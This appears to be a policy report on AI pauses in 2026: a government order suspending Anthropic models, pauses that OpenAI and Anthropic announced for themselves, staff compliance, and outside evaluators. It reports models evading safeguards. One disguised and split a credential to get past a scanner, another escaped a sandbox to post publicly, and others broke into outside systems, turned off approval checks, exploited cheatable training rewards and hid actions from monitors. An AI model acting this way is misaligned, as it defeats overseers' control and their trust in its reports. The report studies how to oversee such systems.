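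In the same month, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI complied even though Altman said he did not like "the government picking the customers". Fable 5 was still offline when the limited release began on 26 June, so OpenAI had good reason to expect that a refusal could lead to an order. A request from a body that has just used its legal powers on a rival is probably much harder to refuse than one from a body that has no such powers.

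### How the suspension ended

The two sides negotiated an end to the suspension. Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes intense daily talks. In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again. The letter also lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days, those employees could lawfully use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not the public version. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew all the controls, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

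Anthropic had made concessions by then. It trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though the classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. It also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms are secret, and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, with no provision for a hearing or appeal.

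### What staff did

No public account describes an Anthropic employee refusing to carry out the shutdown, resigning over it, or using the models in breach of the order. There is also little evidence of what staff thought. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Employees and Industry Experts Allege Trump's Model Meddling is Targeted* cites a New York Times report that some employees were convinced the administration was trying to harm the business. The few employees whose roles are publicly known helped to resolve the dispute. Officials told Axios that they would meet Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, three of the company's senior technical staff.

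This is weak evidence that staff complied willingly. An employee who broke the order might have committed a crime, so they would be unlikely to tell a reporter. Withdrawing a public model also takes only a few people, so most staff never had to decide whether to help. The company's foreign employees did have to comply themselves, because from Friday evening they could not lawfully use models that some of them had presumably helped to build. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic cut off their access centrally or relied on them to stop. If it cut them off, they too had little opportunity to disobey.

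### What customers could see

The suspension of Fable 5 was the easiest kind of pause to check because Fable 5 was a public service. Anyone with an account could see that it was gone. Hundreds of millions of people could check this, so the company could not have quietly kept the service open to the public.

Compliance was much harder to check for Mythos. Anthropic had earlier given about 200 organisations a version called Mythos Preview, and some of them still had it during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed this, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, but the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Anthropic described the order as covering only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which would exempt the preview. But Lutnick had written of "the Mythos or Fable models",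 and the European agency's loss of access suggests that Anthropic may have applied the nationality rule to the preview too. Just Security noted that the government had not published the order. Without its terms, customers who still had the preview could not tell whether their access breached it.

Customers also depend on the company to label its models honestly. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A less candid company could serve a withdrawn model under the name of a permitted one, and customers could tell only from the quality of the answers.

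Outsiders could not see whether Anthropic's staff kept using the models internally. The order did not stop American employees from using either model, and Anthropic did not say in either of its two statements whether they did. Some internal use probably continued, since the company had to test its new classifier against the technique that had worked on Fable 5. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, also tested the old and new safeguards.

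Outsiders could not observe training either. The published parts of the order did not require Anthropic to stop training a successor. Mayer Brown thought that a broad reading could require licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure. This might have slowed training, but no outsider could have measured the effect.

### How legal force changes an employee's choice

Anthropic's rivals did not pause. The company noted in its statement that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered equally capable of what Amazon had demonstrated, remained in everyday use. In the earlier calculation, an employee who is sure that nobody else is pausing complies with an order only if P, the penalty for carrying on, is greater than L, her loss from pausing alone. A large enough penalty can therefore make her comply without any evidence about rivals, whereas a request would depend on verification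 that they were pausing too.

Anthropic's potential loss from complying (L) was not small. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. But the penalty for refusing (P) was very large. An individual who wilfully violates the Export Control Reform Act faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, and the company can also be penalised. An engineer who gave a foreign colleague access to Fable 5 would have risked prison, a heavier penalty than the job loss she would risk by ignoring a board committee.

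Anthropic also called the order a misunderstanding and expected to restore access soon, so L was lower than it would be for a long or open-ended halt. A six-month suspension, with customers leaving for OpenAI, would have been a harder test of whether staff would comply.

An order also changes whom staff blame. When executives choose to accept a committee's request, colleagues who dislike that choice can hold it against them. Anthropic could argue that it had no choice. Gizmodo described anger at the administration, and even some OpenAI employees defended Anthropic. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's staff blamed their own directors. A sense of betrayal may therefore do less damage inside a company when the demand comes from outside and is legally binding, because staff who comply can still agree with colleagues that it is unfair.

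Staff who think an order is wrong can also obey it and leave the argument to a court. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls after 18 days, which left very little time for a lawsuit. The possibility of a legal challenge may still help people comply, since they can obey an order without treating that as agreement. A researcher who disagrees with a committee's request usually can't go to court and has to argue her case inside the company.

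The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) warns that companies may cooperate less, and disclose fewer vulnerabilities, if the government responds to disclosures with recalls. It recommends giving companies written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, set timelines and a way to appeal. The same concern applies to staff, since an engineer might hesitate to record a flaw in her team's model if the report could get the model taken off the market the same day.

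### Other powers to stop a model

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic had itself proposed in a June policy framework that governments should have the legal power to stop any release that carried a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", with fines tied to global revenue. Its objection on 12 June was to the lack of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

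Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That makes the request an order in the sense used here. The fine falls on the company, so an engineer has less at stake personally than under US export law. A withdrawal would apply only to the European market, and the company could keep selling the model elsewhere.

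The most severe proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes a permanent ban on developing AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and a temporary halt to developing certain advanced models. A new federal department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet, modify them or make them inoperative. The bill could therefore apply to models that no customer has used.

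The bill would also allow prison sentences of up to 20 years, but these would apply to certain company decision-makers and to people outside companies who recklessly break the law. An ordinary engineer at an AI company would not obviously be covered. The threat would mainly affect executives, giving them a strong personal reason to make sure their staff complied. The bill is still in committee.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

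In autumn 2026, Anthropic began circulating its own draft bill, which would give the government a narrow power to stop models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of the model killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a judge of the federal District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other agency or official could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

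The June suspension would probably have failed this test. The government would have had to persuade a judge that a way of finding a few minor vulnerabilities, most or all of which weaker models could also find, threatened imminent disaster. But staff might find an order under the draft easier to accept than Lutnick's letter, because a judge would have looked at the evidence first.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* notes that the thresholds are high and were written by a company the law would regulate. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed has caused damage or deaths on that scale. This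 does not show that the test can't be met, since the test concerns foreseeable risk rather than past harm. The requirement that the risk be imminent is probably the greater obstacle, because an oversight body that wants a pause will often have only early and uncertain evidence.

Anthropic replied that the draft followed its June framework, and called the policies "sensible". The draft would also override some state AI laws, which Democrats have resisted in other bills. On 30 November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published proposals that went further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wanted a power to block training as well as deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain limits and its safeguards have not kept up. His proposals would let states set stricter rules. He argued that the public would be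 at risk if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments.

In early November, the draft was still preliminary and private, according to Baker Botts. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring expects them to press for a law on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain with a Republican president in office (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). For now, the power the US government has used to stop a model is the one in Lutnick's letter, and he has reserved the right to use it again.

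## The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under a government order. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI also paused parts of their own research without such an order. Most of these pauses affected training, testing and internal use, which outsiders can barely observe. They are closer than the Fable suspension to the kind of pause a worried oversight body might want, but nearly all the evidence about them comes from the companies themselves.

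### What stopped, and why

OpenAI paused internal use of a model that was built to work alone for long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. When a scanner stopped it from using a login credential, for example, it split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them as the program ran. OpenAI added a monitor that follows whole sessions instead of single actions, tested it on replays of earlier misbehaviour, and restored limited access several weeks before disclosing the episode on 20 July.

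That month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

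On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in, might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks without human help, and it slowed the model's development and release. By 1 September, it thought the safeguards were good enough to release Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because an outside partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The company responded by pausing some evaluations and some reinforcement learning, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also disclosed that earlier, in April, it had frozen changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks it trains models on. Some of these tasks rewarded cheating, and the company was producing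 new ones faster than it could check them.

OpenAI's widest pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI permanently ended that training run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Inference means running a model that has already been trained. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

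The company named in the first column of this table took each decision, though an oversight body may have asked for some of them.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | What ended it | Who outside could confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April (disclosed 31 August) | Changes to production training environments, for about a month | Testing and repair of those environments | A rebuilt review process and new certification of repaired environments | Nobody named |
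| OpenAI, before July (disclosed 20 July) | Internal use of one long-horizon model | Work on the model's safeguards | New monitoring, tested on replays | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, after the July break-in (announced 18 August) | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Other research and customer products | More secure research environments and wider monitoring | Nobody named |
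| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, 7 August to September | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra work that met the new security standard | OpenAI's own judgement that the safeguards were sufficient | Customers, for the release only |
| Anthropic, summer (disclosed 31 August) | External cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, internal ones | Work on sandboxes and monitoring | Stronger isolation and new rules for outside testers | The testers whose evaluations stopped |
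| Anthropic, summer (disclosed 31 August) | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, for several weeks | Lower-risk environments | A classifier that blocks escape attempts; some environments stayed paused | Nobody named |
| OpenAI, September (announced 25 September) | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for the most capable models | ChatGPT and the public API | Repairs and attempts to break the new defences; work resumed on 1 October | Not customers, whose services kept running |
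| OpenAI, reported 28 September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Releases of other models | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Customers, for the release only |

### Who made the decisions

In its August announcement, OpenAI did not say who had decided on the halt or name any outsider who had checked it. In November, it described its pauses and the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra as "pacing", and said that its Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. This describes a general process, so the committee could have required a particular halt, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. Kolter's testimony about two requests for delay does not settle the matter, because the trial in which he gave it ended in May, before any of the summer pauses.

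The government does not seem to have asked for the Astra delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI was acting under its own Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, which requires adequate safeguards before work on such a model can continue at full speed. Staff may accept a rule like this more easily than a new request, because the company adopted it before anyone had put a year's work into Astra and wanted to defend that work. But the company can change the rule, and it was already rewriting the framework in August.

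Outsiders did influence Anthropic by giving it information. It began its investigation in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. But Anthropic's own findings might have led to the same pauses.

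### How staff behaved

A company's announcement that it has paused work does not show that its staff complied, because a few people may have stopped the work centrally. Most of the evidence about what staff thought is second-hand. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Dan Shipper, who runs the software and media company Every, as saying that researchers had "a lot of real concern internally" because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first believed. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had led mission alignment. Axios did not report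 that they left over the pace of development, so their departures only weakly support Freedman's view.

If he is right, employees' threat to leave, which brought Altman back in 2023, gave executives a reason to slow down in 2026. Many Anthropic employees also signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. But a researcher could support an industry-wide slowdown and still resent a halt to her own project.

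The 20 September incident is better evidence of how staff behave when they are supposed to stop something. The Chinese news site Qianlong reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

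A month earlier, OpenAI had said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If that rule applied to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed. OpenAI's central shutdown system would not have helped much, because the delay was in deciding to pause.

OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion and gave no indication that anyone wanted the run to continue. An engineer who expects a run to stop automatically could reasonably assume that all is well if it continues. An oversight body's request could fail in the same way if each staff member assumed that someone else had the authority to act on it.

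Anthropic found a similar weakness in its review of training environments. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic did not say why. The reviewers may have made honest mistakes or been reluctant to hold up a colleague's work. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. When a pause depends on many small judgements about risk, staff have many chances to let work through without refusing to comply.

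A company can give staff work to do during a pause, as Anthropic did in its April freeze when it asked the owners of training environments to test and repair them. In a separate security effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and rotated some researchers out of training work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Staff might accept such a pause more easily than an open-ended halt, because they can see how their own work would end it, but Anthropic did not report what they thought of it.

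### How progress can continue during a pause

A company can comply fully with the terms of a pause while continuing much of its research. OpenAI's two-week halt covered reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment", which, read literally, excludes models meant only for research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that other research and work on customer products also continued. By 1 September, OpenAI was describing the halt as a pause in "certain frontier training". Readers might have imagined a much broader pause from the headline of Heath (2026), *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, which TIME summarised as a pause in "frontier training efforts".

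The September pause was wider, but it applied only to OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI held its DevDay developer conference on 29 September, while the pause was in force. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, the company released GPT-6.1 Sol there, an improved version of its cheaper model. This did not break the pause. Although the press had described the pause as a halt, it covered neither releases nor less capable models.

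The most capable models can also be only slightly better than the rest. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, at about a fifth of the cost. If the two were anywhere near as close in September, researchers who lost access to the strongest model could have done much of the same coding with the permitted one.

Some exemptions from a pause are necessary. OpenAI could end the September pause only after testing its new defences, which it did by having teams of AI agents try to escape. OpenAI said in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had used its "strongest models" for this. Unless those were different from the "most capable models" covered by the pause, OpenAI must have allowed some of the tool-using inference that it had halted. This was reasonable, because weak agents would have been a poor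 test. But an outsider who could see only computing power and network traffic would have trouble telling such tests from research into making agents better at hacking.

Staff can also move to projects that a pause does not cover. Suppose a two-week pause covers a share c of the work that moves a company forward. Staff shift a share m of the freed effort and computing power to other projects, where it is a fraction u as useful. The share of progress lost is then

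c(1 − mu).

If c is 0.5, m is 0.8 and u is 0.5, the company loses 0.3 of its normal progress, or about 4 days out of 14. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the length of a pause is a poor measure of its effect. An inspector who correctly confirmed that the named projects had stopped for all 14 days would overestimate the delay by a factor of more than three if they took it to be 14 days. An oversight body could prevent this by limiting total computing power for research as well as the named projects, though it would then need exemptions for safety work.

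The timing of announcements makes it even harder for rivals to know what a company has paused. On 14 August Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. It later said that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, so some of them were probably paused on 14 August. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause particular environments without pausing whole models, but rivals could not have inferred the environment pause from the August statement.

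OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, staff at another company who relied on public statements could have made the opposite error, believing that their main rival was still paused. Their estimate b in the earlier calculation would then have been too high. Anyone who had paused on that basis would have felt cheated on learning the truth, and would probably trust the next announcement less.

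### Stopping the agents as well as the people

AI companies increasingly use software agents to do research, and an agent can work for days without human input. An engineer could comply with a pause and go home while the agents she had started that morning continued the research.

During an internal test, OpenAI's long-horizon model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that significantly improved the result. The model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the contest's instructions were to submit work to the public site GitHub, and the model followed those instead, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to do so.

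OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited the method, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the contest. A pause at OpenAI then would not have stopped the research, because a competitor's model was already building on it.

The episode also suggests why telling agents to stop may not be enough. An agent can receive conflicting instructions, and this one followed the instruction that let it finish its task. Agents can also start other agents. In a replay after OpenAI added its new safeguards, the model launched a second session of the company's coding tool with the approval checks switched off, though it did not need to. OpenAI rated this as a minor fault, but during a pause, an engineer who closed the session she knew about might leave another one running.

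Monitoring can miss such activity. OpenAI reported in October that agents in its own tests had escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It found no easy route to the internet that also hid an agent's activity from its monitors. But in a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. These findings show that a company could sincerely believe its agents had stopped and be wrong, although the tests concerned limits on access and do not show that any agent would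 ignore a pause.

A more reliable approach is to cut off the agents' access to computing power, credentials and tools. OpenAI did something like this after the July break-in, and reviewed each workload before allowing it to resume. Monitoring the resumed workloads added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

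If AI agents do more of the research, a pause may depend less on the consent of most staff. Agents don't own shares or get job offers from rivals, and a central system can stop thousands of them at once. But a single employee with the right credentials could restart thousands. The earlier calculation about ten teams that could each break a pause would then apply to everyone able to launch agents on the company's computers, which may be many more than ten people.

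### From the September pause to GPT-6.2 Astra

On 20 September, the day of the incident, OpenAI stopped only the affected training run. It later decided on a wider halt, which it announced on 25 September, and on 1 October it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on its most advanced models. OpenAI counted the September pause as 11 days, starting from 20 September, but the wider halt lasted at least six days and probably less than 11.

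The company had set two conditions for resuming: confirming that it had closed the gap in its network, and testing its systems further. By its own account, it met both and also tightened network restrictions and improved its shutdown systems. It did not resume training the model that had contacted the chatbot, even though the reward system had correctly penalised that behaviour.

On 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol to paying customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) cites the company's claim that the new Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected version of the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or was trained separately. Customers who had expected a new Astra in October waited about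 two and a half to seven weeks longer.

OpenAI also rates the new model as more dangerous in some respects. Both GPT-6.2 models have a "critical" rating for cybersecurity risk, and Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The pauses therefore seem to have changed the safeguards around OpenAI's models more than the direction of its research, which is consistent with the purpose OpenAI gave for them.

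### The case for limited pauses, and the reply

OpenAI argues that it cannot learn everything it needs from tests before deployment. Its long-horizon model failed in ways that only showed up when staff used it, and the company wrote new tests based on those failures. On this view, limited use makes models safer if the company monitors them closely and can stop them. OpenAI gave a similar reason for continuing smaller training runs in August, when it wanted more evidence of how its models behaved before starting the largest run. A complete halt would have stopped some of the work OpenAI needed to do before resuming.

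Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where it puts safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the industry, which would guard against a race to the bottom. It sees its own pauses as examples of pacing within a company. For the industry, it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" and said the world would benefit from having one as soon as possible. An oversight body could agree and still ask Anthropic to pause before its rivals did.

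Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the company's August pause a positive sign. In her view, pacing means laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and no fixed delay can guarantee that. Freedman was less sure that laboratories would take enough time, and said the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify internally that their models behave as intended.

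Other critics focus on how little stopped. In August, Axios wrote of the two companies that "neither is stopping". *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an online commentary, calls Anthropic's halt to cyber evaluations relatively minor and says its pause in higher-risk training mattered more, but was probably smaller than OpenAI's. The commentary also warns that a classifier that only blocks an escape attempt is no real protection, and that a human must be alerted and look into it. Anthropic's classifier for evaluations does alert a human, but OpenAI's experience in September suggests that this may not be enough to stop a run quickly.

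The critics' strongest argument is about who decides when to resume. In its assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic later acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed any sign of misbehaviour this severe. A company whose tests missed a problem before a pause may miss another when deciding whether to end it. OpenAI's September pause had clear conditions for ending, but the company itself judged whether it had met them.

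A limited pause seems reasonable for repairing a known fault, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses did produce specific repairs. They are much weaker evidence about whether staff would comply with a pause meant to give people time to study a danger that nobody yet knows how to fix. Staff would then have no list of repairs to work through and no clear date for returning to their projects, and each week would give rivals more time to get ahead.

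## How a pause could be checked from outside

OpenAI judged for itself that it had met its conditions for resuming training on 1 October 2026, and it told the public three weeks later. On 15 October, before OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic announced that it had given six embedded evaluators much of the access they would need to check a similar decision. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's.

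### METR's terms at Anthropic

The six researchers work for METR, the nonprofit that also took part in the reviews of OpenAI's monitoring. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the withheld information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment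 (making models behave as intended).

Anthropic's outside evaluators fall into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the lowest tier get less information, carry out narrow investigations, and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on those terms. The lowest tier would be of little use for checking a pause, because Anthropic would decide whether the findings were published.

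METR could probably tell if Anthropic continued a large training run it had promised to stop. Such a run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the risk assessment teams presumably need to know what the company is training. A small team that kept using a halted model would be harder to notice. If Anthropic halted external deployment, METR might be able to confirm that the model had left the public service but not see which customers still had it, because the arrangement excludes customer data. The pauses Anthropic disclosed in August all came before this arrangement, so they did not test it.

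Outsiders who see only finished models could check even less, because testing a finished model would not reveal whether engineers had stopped work on its successor. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that until recently evaluators often tested only the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, during internal use, and that many depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

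METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, with less access. For a review in October 2025, METR used internal documents that Anthropic shared, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For another review, it saw five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It drew on that evidence again when it assessed the company's February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer with that kind of access learns mostly what the company shares or what the reviewer thinks to ask about. Someone who works in the company's offices and has a company laptop can also come across things by accident, which is how OpenAI's directors learned of the GPT-4 test in India.

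If METR discovered a breach, it could publish the fact but could not stop the work. Publication puts some pressure on a company. When METR (2026) published its review of the February report in May, it attached an updated version because it expected Anthropic to change the report's public text. But revising a document is a much smaller concession than shutting down a training run, and this exchange took months, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days by the company's own count.

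### OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators

OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research, which ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026, gave the evaluators less freedom. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. They could examine internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it issued to them never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

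The pilot may have overlapped with OpenAI's two-week halt in reinforcement learning, but the researchers were there to test a monitoring system. If they had noticed that the training was continuing anyway, OpenAI would have had considerable influence over whether anyone outside learned of it.

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length and argues that they fall well short of the promise. He notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which include a promise to pause.

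Some of the assessors might still notice a breach during their other work. METR, which is to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, would probably notice if that run continued during a pause, but it might not know about other runs. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, so it may be closest to the work as it happens. However, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi compares its role to contract work.

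Apollo's assessment covers internal use as well as training. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. The team could find a model in use when it should be idle, but its access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, but not simply because it is unfavourable. By December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that the main questions might go unanswered, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

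Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

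The agreement does give Transluce a direct route to a body that can halt a release, which METR is not known to have at Anthropic. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, bypassing executives if necessary. Evaluators who found that the company was breaking a pause could use such a route to tell people with the authority to act. Transluce itself is unlikely to discover a violation, because it will mostly be reading test results.

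OpenAI has replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects these relationships to deepen. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement six technology companies signed in September. Zvi finds that plausible but points out that Altman's earlier promise went further.

### Small teams, chosen by the company

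Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs criticized Anthropic's arrangement with METR, saying that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argued that METR's team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and that something would go unreviewed. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks. Krell replied that banks get whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of established practice.

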